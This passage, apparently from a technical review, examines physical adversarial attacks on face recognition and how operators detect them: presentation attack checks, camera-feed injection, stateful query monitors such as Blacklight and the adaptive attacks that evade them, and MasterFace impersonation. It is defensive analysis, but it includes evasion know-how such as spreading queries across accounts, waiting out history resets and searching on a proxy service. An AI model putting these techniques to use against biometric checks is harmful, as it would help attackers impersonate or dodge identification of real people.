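| Texture | ink dots or interference patterns from a screen | abnormal only at the patch |
| Depth | the face is flat | almost normal |
| Infrared | paper and screens look different from skin | abnormal only at the patch |
| Challenge and response | a still picture can't blink or turn on request | the wearer complies |

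Three of the four checks depend on how much weight the software gives to one small area, and the last gives no protection. Yang and colleagues' partial 3D-printed masks offer some direct evidence, because they usually passed commercial services' false-face checks.

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes SentiNet among the methods that specifically target patches on faces. SentiNet finds the region that most influences the recognition result, lays it over other images and tests whether the model gets those wrong too. A region that changes everyone's predicted identity is probably an adversarial patch. This test could cause false alarms on a fragile model such as FaceNet, because a strip of another person's forehead was often enough to fool it.

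Wang and colleagues also describe a method that finds adversarial accessories by comparing a suspicious face with a reference photograph, region by region. Another method, UniFAD, trains a single detector on adversarial attacks, digital manipulation and physical deception, so that it doesn't depend on the signs of one kind of attack.

### Two error rates for PAD

The international standard for testing PAD, ISO/IEC 30107-3, separates two kinds of error:

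- **Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):** the share of attacks of one type that the software accepts as genuine.
- **Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):** the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks.

Calculating APCER separately for each type of attack prevents easily detected attacks from hiding a weakness against others. If a system accepts 4 of 200 printed photographs and 8 of 20 masks, its APCER is 2% for photographs and 40% for masks. Pooling the two would give only 5.5%, because most of the attacks in the test were photographs.

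Neither rate includes the recognition step, which can stop an attack that PAD accepts. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of custom silicone masks on two commercial recognition systems. Up to 28.2% of the mask attacks succeeded when the threshold allowed one false match in 1,000, but the systems stopped them when it allowed one in 10,000. Ibsen and colleagues also note that PAD makes many more errors on types of attack missing from its training data.

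### Faces printed on T-shirts

The T-shirt study, published in April 2026, shows how a check can fail on a new attack and how a simple rule can fix it. The attacker covers their own face and wears a shirt with an ordinary picture of a face, without an optimised pattern, so that the system recognises the face on the shirt.

The database has 1,608 attacks, made with 100 shirts printed with faces and eight wearers in eight poses or situations. Three face detectors found the printed face in over 99% of cases on average. When wearers covered their real face with their hands, the detectors found the real face in only 7.6% of cases. In earlier work with these shirts, two recognition systems accepted about 99% of attacks when the attacker knew the reference photograph.

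The same earlier work tried five PAD methods. The best had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, meaning that at the threshold where both error rates are equal, it accepted about one in eight attacks and rejected the same share of genuine users. Depth is also unreliable here, because an attacker can put a hand or an object under the shirt to give the picture some shape.

Most PAD software examines only the cropped face, so it has no information about where the face is on the body. Ibsen and colleagues run a person detector on the whole image and measure the distance from the top of the person down to the top of the lowest face. Suppose the image is 720 pixels high, the box around the person starts 60 pixels from the top, and the software divides the distance by the image height. A real face starting at 80 pixels scores 20/720, or 0.03, while a face on a shirt starting at 400 pixels scores 340/720,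 or 0.47.

With a threshold between about 0.3 and 0.4, the rule separated all 1,608 attacks from 152 genuine presentations. The genuine presentations came from only 19 people, in front of a plain white wall, and the threshold came from the same data. Even if the 152 presentations were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true BPCER of about 2%.

Ibsen and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker might hold the printed face in front of their own. The method also shares the weaknesses of its person detector, YOLOv7. As published, it returns no score if the detector finds nobody. A shirt that combined a printed face with a pattern that hides the wearer from the detector might cause this, so a secure system would have to refuse entry when there is no score.

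### When the camera feed is false

In an injection attack, like the one in the Shanghai tax fraud, all these checks examine images that the attacker supplied. A recording of the victim has real skin texture, and face-swapping software can respond to a request to turn the head. APCER counts only attacks shown to the camera, so a low value is no evidence that a system can detect a replaced feed. The PercepGuard paper also excludes digital tampering, because anyone with that much access might be able to change the detector's output too, which the paper considers a problem for intrusion detection.

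Defenders have to monitor the path from the lens to the software. They can check whether the device's operating system has been modified or a virtual camera is supplying the video. If trusted hardware signs each frame with a secret key, a server can verify where the frame came from. Metadata such as the camera model, resolution and frame timing can reveal a carelessly substituted video, but an attacker who controls the device may be able to copy the expected values.

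An app can check for a live camera feed by changing a capture setting instead of asking the person to do something. Suppose it halves the exposure time at a random moment. Before any automatic correction, the measured brightness of a patch of skin should fall from 0.6 to about 0.3 in the next frames, and the image should become noisier. If a recording were being played into the app, the brightness would stay at 0.6.

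An attacker who can read the request could darken the false video to match, so the test is stronger if the change is unpredictable and the response must arrive within a few frames. Phones also correct brightness automatically, which can cancel the expected change and make the system reject a genuine user. A developer would therefore need to measure false rejections on many phone models and detection rates against attackers who know about the challenge.

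## Monitoring queries and patterns of use

The monitors described so far examine images that contain an attack. An operator can also search the log of past queries for someone still developing an adversarial pattern by trial and error, and may catch them before the pattern works.

### Why trial and error takes so many queries

An attacker without white-box access can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and seeing how the score changes. Suppose a face recognition service returns a similarity of 0.800 for a photograph with a pattern on it. Brightening one square of the pattern slightly gives 0.798, and brightening a different square instead gives 0.801. After these three queries, the attacker knows which way to change both squares. A pattern with 1,000 squares would take 1,001 queries, and the attacker has to measure again after each small adjustment to the pattern. Changing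 many squares at random at once gives a rough estimate from fewer queries, but the images submitted are still nearly identical.

Each query reveals less if the service returns only a decision, without a score. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for this situation, uses about 96% of its queries to estimate gradients, according to *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025).

Most commercial services limit how fast a customer can send queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues list several of these limits. Their forehead patch took about 10,000 queries to compute.

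| Service and limit | Time for 10,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Azure Face, free: 20 a minute | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Face++, basic commercial plan: about 3 a second | 56 minutes |
| Azure Face, paid: 10 a second by default | 17 minutes |

These limits delay an attacker by a working day at most. The price is not much of an obstacle either. *From Head to Tail* (2025), a paper on reconstructing faces from recognition models, puts it at $0.001 or more per call, so 10,000 queries would cost at least about $10. It also says that a provider can easily detect large numbers of similar requests, but gives no measurements to support this.

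### Distance to earlier queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first stateful detector, a monitor that searches the query history for signs that someone is constructing an adversarial example. An encoder network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to an image and a rotated, cropped or brightened copy, and different lists to unrelated images. For each new query, the monitor finds the k nearest earlier queries from the same account and flags the new query if their average distance from it is below a threshold.

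The table shows a made-up example with k = 3, a threshold of 1.5 and five earlier queries.

| New query | Distances to earlier queries | Mean of the three smallest | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph | 3.9, 4.2, 4.5, 5.1, 5.6 | 4.2 | no |
| Photograph the user has already sent once | 0.6, 3.9, 4.2, 4.8, 5.0 | 2.9 | no |
| Fourth version of the same photograph | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 4.4, 4.9 | 0.3 | yes |

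Averaging over several neighbours prevents one accidental duplicate from raising an alarm. Chen, Carlini and Wagner used 50 neighbours (k = 50) and set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order.

One test of the monitor used a classifier of very small photographs. One attack made 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, and another made 14,720 and triggered 288. Both come to about one detection for every 51 queries. The monitor clears an account's history after each detection and must then record 50 queries before it can flag another, so it caught both attacks about as early as its design allows.

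An attacker who knows about the monitor can alter each query so that the series looks less repetitive. The most effective method that Chen, Carlini and Wagner found succeeded in 76% of attempts and triggered 97 detections on average. If the service closes an account at each detection, the attacker needs about 97 accounts for one adversarial example. Opening that many would be expensive if each required a verified bank card, but not if an email address were enough. The researchers also estimated that avoiding detection completely would raise the attacker's cost from about $20 to about $1,500 at 2019 prices.

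### Fingerprints in a shared store

Per-account histories fail if an attacker can simply continue the search from a new account. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compare every query with those from all users. To make this fast enough, Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into steps of 50, so most faint changes disappear.
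2. It writes the values out in one long line and slides a window along it, 20 values wide for small images.
3. It converts each window into a hash, a code that changes completely if any value in the window changes. Nobody can feasibly turn the hash back into pixels, and a secret random ingredient stops attackers from predicting it.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50.
5. It flags the image if more than 25 of the 50 match those of any one earlier image.

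A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which form 3,053 windows. Changing one value affects at most 20 windows, so on average less than one of the 50 hashes changes. Unrelated images rarely share any hashes.

Blacklight detected every attack in tests on four image collections, including one of traffic signs. On the traffic signs, it raised its first alarm after 2 to 22 queries, depending on the attack. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false positive rate was below 0.1%.

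Li, Shan and colleagues also tested the per-account monitor against persistent attackers. It flagged fewer than 2% of their queries, and 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. The share is low because the monitor starts again after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51. Flagging so few queries is enough if banning the account stops the attacker, but not if the attacker has other accounts.

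Shared storage also takes little space and computation. Fingerprints for a million images take up about 2 gigabytes, and search time stays roughly the same as the store grows. By contrast, comparing one larger image directly with a million others took 23 minutes.

### Adaptive attacks and whole sequences

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, showed that adaptive attacks could raise the success rate against query monitors from almost 0% to almost 100%. These monitors are vulnerable because an attacker can learn about the threshold from each alarm or rejection.

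*Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed the problem, reporting that an adaptive attack succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, a similar monitor. The paper's own monitor reduced the success rate to 4.08%. It links each query to the most similar earlier one and examines the shape of the resulting network. An attack tends to produce a tree, because the attacker tries many variants of one image, moves to a better one and tries many variants of that. Ordinary queries do not form this structure, and an attacker cannot remove it by keeping each pair of queries just far enough apart.

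Park and colleagues look at how the queries change. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three successive queries, they compute the cosine similarity between the changes x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. Suppose an attacker adds independent random noise u₁, u₂ and u₃ to one image. In an image with thousands of pixels, the three noise patterns are almost at right angles and equally long, so

(u₂ − u₁) · (u₃ − u₂) ≈ −‖u‖²

Each change is about √2 ‖u‖ long, so the cosine is close to −1/2. The original image cancels out, so the value doesn't depend on what the picture shows. HopSkipJump produces many values near −1/2, whereas ordinary queries produce a broad spread. A small network that examines the last 256 values detected each of six standard attacks at least 99.4% of the time.

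This calculation needs successive queries from the same attacker. On a busy service, other customers' images would arrive in between, so the operator would presumably have to separate the traffic by account. Attackers with many accounts could then become a problem again.

### The time pattern of the outputs

In June 2026, Lee, Fang and Chang of the National University of Singapore proposed a monitor that also examines the model's answers, in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. The monitor starts with a similarity check like Blacklight's but with more randomness, which makes the threshold harder to find. The check is deliberately sensitive, so it produces many false alarms. A second step removes most of them based on how the model's confidence changes over each series of similar queries.

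An attacker chooses each query in the light of earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. The Ljung–Box test measures whether values in a series depend on the values before them. Its main ingredient is the autocorrelation, which for neighbouring scores s is

r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sᵢ₊₁ − s̄) / Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

where s̄ is the average score. For a steady decline of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, r is 0.4. The same five scores in the order 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 give −0.2, which is also the average over all possible orders. Five scores are too few to draw a conclusion, and Lee and colleagues require a series of at least 15.

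Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary images and stills from video cameras. On ImageNet, averaged over five attacks, the new monitor had a true positive rate of 1.00 and a false positive rate of 0.06. Blacklight with its default settings had a true positive rate of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 0.42. Tuning Blacklight lowered its false positive rate to 0.00, but also lowered its true positive rate to 0.54. The new monitor's false positive rate was 0.00 on the smaller CIFAR-10 images and reached 0.09 for one attack on ImageNet.

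It is unclear what the 0.06 measures. For this test, Lee and colleagues define it as the share of flagged queries that were not part of an attack, and they define the true positive rate as the share that were. Those two shares would have to add up to 1, but the published figures do not.

Another test counts whole series of 50 queries, which makes its results easier to interpret. The table shows how many of 100 series each monitor flagged on ImageNet.

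| Monitor | Attacks | Random images | One image with random noise | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, Blacklight with its default settings flagged all 100 series of camera stills. The new monitor flagged none, but its actual false alarm rate on stills of this kind could still be as high as about 3%.

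The main doubt is whether a camera's scores show no pattern over time, as the monitor assumes. Someone who walks towards a camera gets larger in the picture, and a detector's confidence may rise steadily from frame to frame. The monitor passed a fair test of this on the scenes in the 100 series, which contained successive stills. In the mixed test, however, the stills were in random order, which removes any such trend.

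The adaptive test is also incomplete. In trials on 20 images from each collection, an attack designed to evade similarity checks never succeeded within 50,000 queries. But Lee and colleagues ran it against the similarity check alone, and they describe no attack meant to disguise the drift in the scores.

### Cameras that see the same scene all day

The false alarms on camera stills reflect a general limit. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove that a similarity monitor can lower its false positive rate only by lowering the highest detection rate it could reach. If the attacker adds random noise δ to an image, then

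detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α) )

where α is the false positive rate and M is the average distance between two ordinary queries. K_U and K_L are the most and the least by which the encoder stretches distances.

Suppose the encoder preserves distances exactly, α is 1%, and the attacker's noise has a length of 10. For a photo service whose customers send unrelated pictures, M might be 20, and the bound allows the monitor to catch every attack query. For a fixed camera, M might be 2. The noise is then longer than 2.02, so the monitor can catch almost no attack queries without raising more false alarms. The bound is loose, and it does not guarantee detection even where it permits full detection. However, Hooda and colleagues found the same trade-off for both Blacklight and PIHA in tests with up to a million images.

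Blacklight might work well against an attacker who computes a patch by digitally pasting each version into the same photograph. A patch covering 5% of an image would change roughly 7% of the windows, so about 46 of the 50 hashes would still match. But if the attacker prints each version and shows it to a handheld phone, small movements would probably change most windows, because a hash matches only if every rounded value in the window is the same. With a fixed camera at a door, images of different visitors would match because the wall behind them is the same.

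Surveillance systems also have no accounts to ban, because the operator's own camera sends every frame.

### Attacks that leave little or no trail

Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their approach by definition cannot detect transfer attacks. To make the forehead patch, Kaznacheev and colleagues sent thousands of queries to ArcFace, all versions of the same two photographs. A stateful monitor is designed to detect this kind of repetition. But the patch also fooled FaceNet, which received none of those queries, so a monitor on FaceNet would have had no repetition to detect.

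The strongest impersonation results in earlier trials were also achieved without querying the target. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) lists the 3D-printed masks of Yang and colleagues among three face attacks that make no queries. Other patch methods in its comparison need hundreds of queries or more.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner recommend combining their monitor with adversarial training. In their test, this reduced the success rate of one transferred attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, about the model's ordinary error rate. But the ordinary error rate had risen from 7.8% to 14.6%. The attacks used faint noise, and adversarial training of that kind gave much less protection against adversarial clothing.

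Some attackers do query the target, but only a few times. *RAF* (2022) describes digital attacks on face recognition that are limited to three queries. Most successful dodging attacks needed only one or two, although impersonation was much harder. Three queries are too few for a monitor that averages over 50 neighbours. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated unusually efficient attacks by keeping only ten queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight's detection rate fell for some attacks, and ranged from 31% to 100%.

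Paik, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* how an attacker can do most of the searching where the target cannot see it. They computed "MasterFaces", artificial faces that each match many different people. Many apps buy their face recognition from a commercial provider, and an attacker can buy access to the same service. The researchers spent about $100 on queries to Amazon's service, learned how it arranges faces, and chose a small set of faces that together match as many people as possible. The table gives the share of people in a standard collection whom at least one of the faces would impersonate, at a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000.

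| Login attempts | Randomly chosen faces | MasterFaces |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.199% |
| 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% |

The app under attack would receive at most 30 failed login attempts. The faces are chosen to cover different people, so they would probably not resemble one another enough to trigger a similarity check. Amazon would receive far more traffic, but from a paying customer using the service as intended.

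The researchers used digital images and did not attack any deployed app or show a printed face to a camera. The success rates are low for any one victim, but 30 attempts on each of 10,000 accounts would open about 82 of them, compared with 29 for random faces.

### Failed matches, enrolments and access logs

The MasterFace results are good evidence that a cap on attempts helps. Cutting the number of attempts from 30 to 5 reduces the attacker's chance of success by more than four fifths. The coloured-light attack succeeded in 3.2% of attempts on one commercial product, so with a cap of five attempts the attacker's chance would be 15% (1 − 0.968⁵), assuming the attempts are independent. A cap on each account does not stop an attacker who tries a few faces on many accounts, so an operator would also need to monitor the total number of failures across accounts.

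No published study appears to measure whether repeated failed matches, unusual enrolments or access logs reveal physical adversarial attacks, so the case for monitoring them rests on reasoning. *SEA* (2023), a paper on the forensics of query attacks, describes logging, analysing and sharing evidence of those attacks as under-explored.

For a locked door, the case for monitoring repeated failures is fairly strong. If genuine users failed 2% of the time and failures were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 125,000 sets of three attempts. Real failures are not independent, because a bandaged face or a broken lamp at the door will cause repeated failures. Only a trial with real users could show how often this happens.

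Checking enrolment records for new faces that match several existing users looks less promising. By a rough calculation from the MasterFace figures for Amazon's service, each artificial face matched at least three people on average in a collection of about 10,600, while a random face matched about one. That difference is too small to base an alarm on.

A log of failed matches is almost useless for detecting dodging. A camera that searches for people on a watchlist fails to match nearly everyone who walks past, because few of them are on the list. Someone on the list who wears an effective pattern produces the same log entry as someone who isn't on it.

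### Sixty false alarms for one attacker

Attackers are rare, so a monitor with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose a service has 1,001 users, one of whom is an attacker. The monitor always flags the attacker and wrongly flags 6% of the others. It then raises

- 1 true alarm, and
- 1,000 × 0.06 = 60 false alarms.

One alarm in 61, or 1.6%, is therefore correct. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the operator spends about ten hours finding one attacker. With a false positive rate of 42%, there would be 420 false alarms. To get no more than one false alarm for each true one, the false positive rate would have to be 0.1% or less.

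The 6% figure comes from Lee and colleagues and is used here as an illustration, because their test counted queries, not users. If the monitor wrongly flagged 6% of queries at random and each user sent 50, about 95% of innocent users would get at least one flag. If the monitor judged each user's whole series of queries, as in the test with camera stills, that share could be much lower.

The harm these errors do depends on how the operator responds to an alarm. Banning a user over a 1.6% chance that they are an attacker would be unreasonable. Rejecting one query and asking for another photograph delays an innocent user by only a few seconds, which is why Li, Shan and colleagues prefer rejection to bans. An operator could also add a second check that uses different evidence. If it wrongly confirmed only 5% of the false alarms, three of the 60 would remain.

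### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance recommends monitoring with more confidence than these results justify for physical attacks. NIST's 2025 guide is the most cautious. It mentions query limits and detection of suspicious queries mainly as defences against model theft, and warns that determined, well-resourced attackers can get around them. For evasion attacks, it concentrates on adversarial training and methods that come with a proof.

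MITRE's ATLAS catalogue recommends limiting the number and rate of queries, logging a model's inputs and outputs, and blocking inputs that look adversarial. Its case studies show that attacks happen but do not measure how often these defences stop them. MITRE's own face recognition exercise used a patch computed on a substitute model, so a monitor that looks for similar queries might have found little.

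In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US agency CISA and partners in other countries published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The guidelines advise operators to monitor and log inputs, within privacy rules, so that they can investigate a compromise or misuse. This could include detecting adversarial inputs, but the guidelines give no error rates for detection. Logging is useful for investigation even if automatic detection fails, because operators cannot reconstruct an attack without logs.

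Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. It doesn't prescribe a method or a detection rate. Because the measures are required only "where appropriate", a provider could argue that it need not monitor queries because doing so would achieve little against a printed pattern.

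Article 12 of the same Act sets minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, including the input data for which a search led to a match. A successful dodging attack produces no match, so a log with only the minimum contents would omit the image an investigator needs.

### The privacy cost of keeping face queries

A face recognition service that keeps a history of queries is storing people's faces, and most of those people are not attackers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn that keeping users' queries longer than strictly necessary creates a privacy risk, and partly for that reason they store encodings instead of the queries themselves. Encodings only partly solve the problem for faces. Paik and colleagues cite several attacks that reconstruct a recognisable face from a stolen embedding, and a person cannot change their face after a leak as they would a password.

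Blacklight's hashes are safer to keep, because they cannot feasibly be turned back into pixels and the secret value used to compute them can change each day. They are also less useful to an investigator, who can tell from them that two images were nearly identical but not what either showed.

Deleting records sooner protects users but also helps attackers who are willing to wait. Li, Shan and colleagues calculated that if Blacklight cleared its store every 24 hours, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack they tested. A one-day history may be enough against attacks that need many queries. It would help much less against someone who needs only a few attempts, and storing everybody's faces for longer would not help much either.
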